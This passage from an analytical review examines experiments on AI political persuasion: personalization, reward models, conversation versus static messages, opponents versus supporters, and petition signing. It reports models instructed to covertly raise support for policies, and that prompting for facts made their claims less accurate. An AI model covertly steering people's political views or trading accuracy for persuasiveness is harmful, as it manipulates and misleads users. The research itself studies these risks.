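| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

Opponents moved more than supporters in every row. Chen and colleagues point out that this may not mean conservatives are easier to persuade. The models may argue better for liberal positions, Prolific may attract unusual conservatives, or the pattern may be specific to these two issues. The pattern also reverses for the minimum wage on the original five-point agreement scale, where all four models moved supporters further than opponents. The evidence for a general difference therefore comes from only one issue.

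On in-state tuition, the estimated difference between opponents and supporters also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 8.9 points among opponents and trailed it by 2 points among supporters. Chen and colleagues do not test this contrast. If the four estimates are treated as independent, the two gaps differ by 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.6. That would be statistically significant for a single planned comparison, but this pair is the most striking of several possible ones. There was no similar pattern on the minimum wage. On tuition, though, a sample made up mostly of supporters might have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

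## The 2025 conversation experiments and their 2026 follow-up

A model can learn about a person during a conversation, which it cannot do when writing a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three conversation experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific. The researchers count 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. The experiments used 19 models and 707 policy positions.

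Participants first rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a model. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to increase people's support for the policy, even if they already agreed with it, without revealing that aim. In the control group, people chatted with the model about harmless subjects such as cats or iPhones. Everyone then rated the policy again. The persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes.

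Conversations changed opinions more than static messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. But the advantage may be short-lived. When the researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again a month later, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points and that of its static message from 6.1 to 3.0, so the difference had almost disappeared.

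### What personal information added

In about half of the persuasive conversations, chosen at random, the researchers supplied personal information about the participant. They tried three ways of using it.

- **In the prompt.** In the first experiment, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating of the policy and their written reasons for it.
- **In fine-tuning.** For the second experiment, the researchers trained some models further on 9,270 especially persuasive conversations from the first. About half of these came with personal information.
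- **In a reward model.** In the second and third experiments, some models wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A reward model, which is a second model that scores replies by how persuasive it expects them to be, picked the one to send. For half of the participants, it had their personal information when it chose.

The second and third experiments also added nine details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial opinion and how important the participant considered the issue. GPT-4 had much less information in the 2024 experiment, where it had to infer a reader's views from attributes such as age and religion. Here the models had the participant's own account of what they thought about the policy and why.

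Personal information still added only 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), a gain of about 5% over the 8.5-point effect without it. The 2024 experiment could not have detected a gain this small, and its results do not rule one out.

The average combines 11 estimates for different experiments, types of model and kinds of training, which range from −0.20 to 0.94 points. They vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere. (Cochran's Q, a standard measure of such variation, is 9.9, and chance alone would give 10 on average.) So there is no good evidence that one method of personalization beat another. In the second experiment, personal information seemed to help open models more when they had a reward model, with gains of about 0.9 points compared with 0.25 for models without persuasion training. In the third, which used commercial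 models, the gain was smaller with a reward model (0.35 points) than without one (0.77).

The researchers emphasize that no single estimate exceeds 1 point. Some of the confidence intervals extend above 1 point, and the widest reaches 2.2 points, so a larger gain in a particular setting remains possible.

### Personalization compared with other methods

Most of the other methods added more. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the persuasive effect.

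| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The researchers conclude that post-training and prompting matter more than personalization or model size. But for commercial models, their reward model added barely more than personal information did. The largest gain in the table came from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o, which a campaign can't make itself. A campaign that already has the best commercial model and the best prompt may have few improvements left that would each add much more than half a point.

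The prompt to use facts and evidence probably worked because it led models to make more factual claims. Across the eight prompts in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

Two of the other prompts were also meant to fit the argument to the person. One told the model to find out the person's moral values and present the policy in those terms. The other told it to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing. These conversations were 0.8 and 1.5 points less persuasive, respectively, than those where the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers caution that both techniques may work better for human canvassers, for example because people may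 think an AI has less empathy. Still, the result fits the idea that the best arguments for a policy appeal to nearly everyone, which was one of Hackenburg and Margetts's explanations for their 2024 finding.

### What the personalization test leaves out

The estimate of 0.43 points measures the added effect of giving the model personal information before the conversation starts. It doesn't capture all tailoring, because a model without that information could still adapt to what participants typed. For example, someone who opposes new housing because of traffic in their village will probably mention the traffic by their second message, and the model can then address it.

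Figures in the supplement suggest that models without people's details spent part of the conversation learning them. In the first experiment, people sent fewer messages on average under all eight prompts when the model had their details. With the prompt about moral values, for example, the average in the first round of conversations fell from 7.4 messages to 6.9. Personalized conversations were slightly more persuasive even though they were slightly shorter.

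Measuring the full value of tailoring would require a comparison with a model that cannot adapt at all. The gap between conversations and static messages does not isolate tailoring, because a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments and takes more attention than 200 words of text. The researchers personalized half of the static messages, but they report the effect of personalization only for conversations. About 1,500 people read static messages in the first experiment, enough to detect a gain of around 2 points but not half a point.

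### Initial opponents moved further

The clearest difference between audiences in the study is between people who disagreed with a policy at the start and participants as a whole.

| | All participants | Initial opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 15.9 | 26.5 |

To find the most persuasive conversations, the researchers predicted how far each combination of model, prompt, training and personalization would move opinions. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then measured how far opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each conversation's prediction came from data that excluded it, which reduces the risk of picking conversations that did well by luck.

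The figure of 26.5 comes from the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The accepted manuscript prints 26.1, but it also describes the effect as 74.3% higher than 15.2, which gives 26.5.

The difference between opponents and everybody else is larger than the table shows, because the first column includes the opponents. If opponents made up 40% of participants, for instance, the other 60% would have moved by 5.5 points in an average conversation, compared with 15.2 for opponents.

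One explanation is that opponents started further from the top of the scale and so had more room to move. Participants in the second experiment began at a little over 60 on average, almost 40 points from the top, and an effect of 9.4 points is about 24% of a 40-point distance. If opponents began at 30 on average, which is only a guess, they had 70 points of room, and 15.2 points is 22% of that. For the most persuasive conversations, the shares would be 40% for participants in general and 38% for opponents. On these assumptions, both groups moved about the same fraction of the distance available to them.

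A regression in the supplement also shows the importance of the starting point. For people in the second experiment who talked to an open model without persuasion training, it gives

opinion afterwards = 19.6 + 0.79 × initial opinion

The formula predicts a rise of about 15 points for someone who starts at 20, 9 points for someone who starts at 50 and 3 points for someone who starts at 80. Not all of this is persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, whatever happens in between. Comparing opponents who had a persuasive conversation with opponents in the control group removes this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of opponents having more room to rise.

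Opponents might also be easier to persuade because they have heard fewer of the arguments for the policy, so more of what the model tells them is new. The published results do not separate this explanation from the one based on the scale. Bai and colleagues, however, found that short AI messages worked better on people who already supported the policy.

Whether someone is an initial opponent depends on the issue. The same person may oppose a tax cut and support a new railway, so the result does not identify a kind of voter who is easy to persuade in general. It also does not show whether Labour or Conservative supporters are more persuadable. In the larger set of issues, 49% of the positions leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives, so Conservative supporters would tend to start out opposed more often. In a simple comparison of the two parties' supporters, an effect of starting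 out opposed could therefore look like an effect of party.

### No results by age, education or party

The researchers collected participants' age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They used this information to personalize conversations and to choose training examples. Neither the article nor its supplement reports persuasive effects broken down by any of these characteristics.

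This is a missed opportunity, because the study is much better suited to such comparisons than the earlier studies. It includes about 92,000 persuasive conversations and 10,000 control conversations, with opinions measured before and after each. Based on the published standard errors, it could detect a difference of roughly 1 point between two equal halves of the sample, compared with about 5 points for the 2024 experiment.

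The researchers provided indirect evidence on audience differences when they reran their analysis of model size with participants weighted to match the British population by age, sex and education. The results were similar, so an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to have distorted the relationship between model size and persuasion, but sizable group differences could still exist. For example, if 35% of a sample but 50% of the population were over 50, and older people moved 4 points less than younger ones, weighting would lower the average effect by only 0.6 points. The weighting also didn't account for party, political knowledge or trust in AI.

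The researchers argue that the small gain from personalization supports theories in which people differ little in which messages persuade them, because personalization depends on such differences. This inference is reasonable if the models made good use of the information about each person, but a model that used it badly would also produce a small gain. Even if the inference is right, some groups could still move much further than others whatever the message, as initial opponents did.

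### Supporters were the ones who acted

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Both experiments included GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and the second also included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

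Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They then talked with a model that either tried to get them to sign or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterward, everyone had the chance to sign. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition and submitted the form.

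The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Like Chen and colleagues' results, these figures are changes in a share of people, not shifts on an opinion scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants before and after the conversation how much they supported the petition, on a seven-point scale. In exploratory analyses, the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition at the start, while the effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who had. A check suggested that the upper limit of the scales did not explain this pattern.

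The two results are compatible because the people whose opinions change most may not be the people who are easiest to persuade to sign. Suppose that a conversation raises one person's support from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale. That is a large change, but they are now only neutral and have little reason to sign. Another person starts and stays at 6, but the model may have persuaded them to spend a minute signing for a cause they already believed in.

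Data about people's existing views could therefore help a campaign decide whom to contact, even if it did nothing to improve the messages. The campaign would look for people who don't yet agree with it if it wanted to change minds, and for its supporters if it wanted signatures.

The best methods for changing opinions and getting signatures also differed. In the second experiment, the prompt to give facts about the issue was among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing, either across the eight strategies (r = 0.18) or across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment (r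 = 0.05). This is limited evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because with only eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The split between supporters and others also needs some caution, because it was exploratory and many of the petitions were for causes more popular on the left, such as nuclear disarmament and letting asylum seekers work. Prior supporters were probably more left-wing than other participants, so their politics or related traits could explain some of the difference in signing. Using petitions from both left and right would help separate prior support from these other factors.

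Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons based on opinions, including those between personalized and generic messages, may not hold for behaviour. The 2024 experiment and the 2025 conversation experiments measured only opinions, so they cannot show whether personal information would help a model get people to act.
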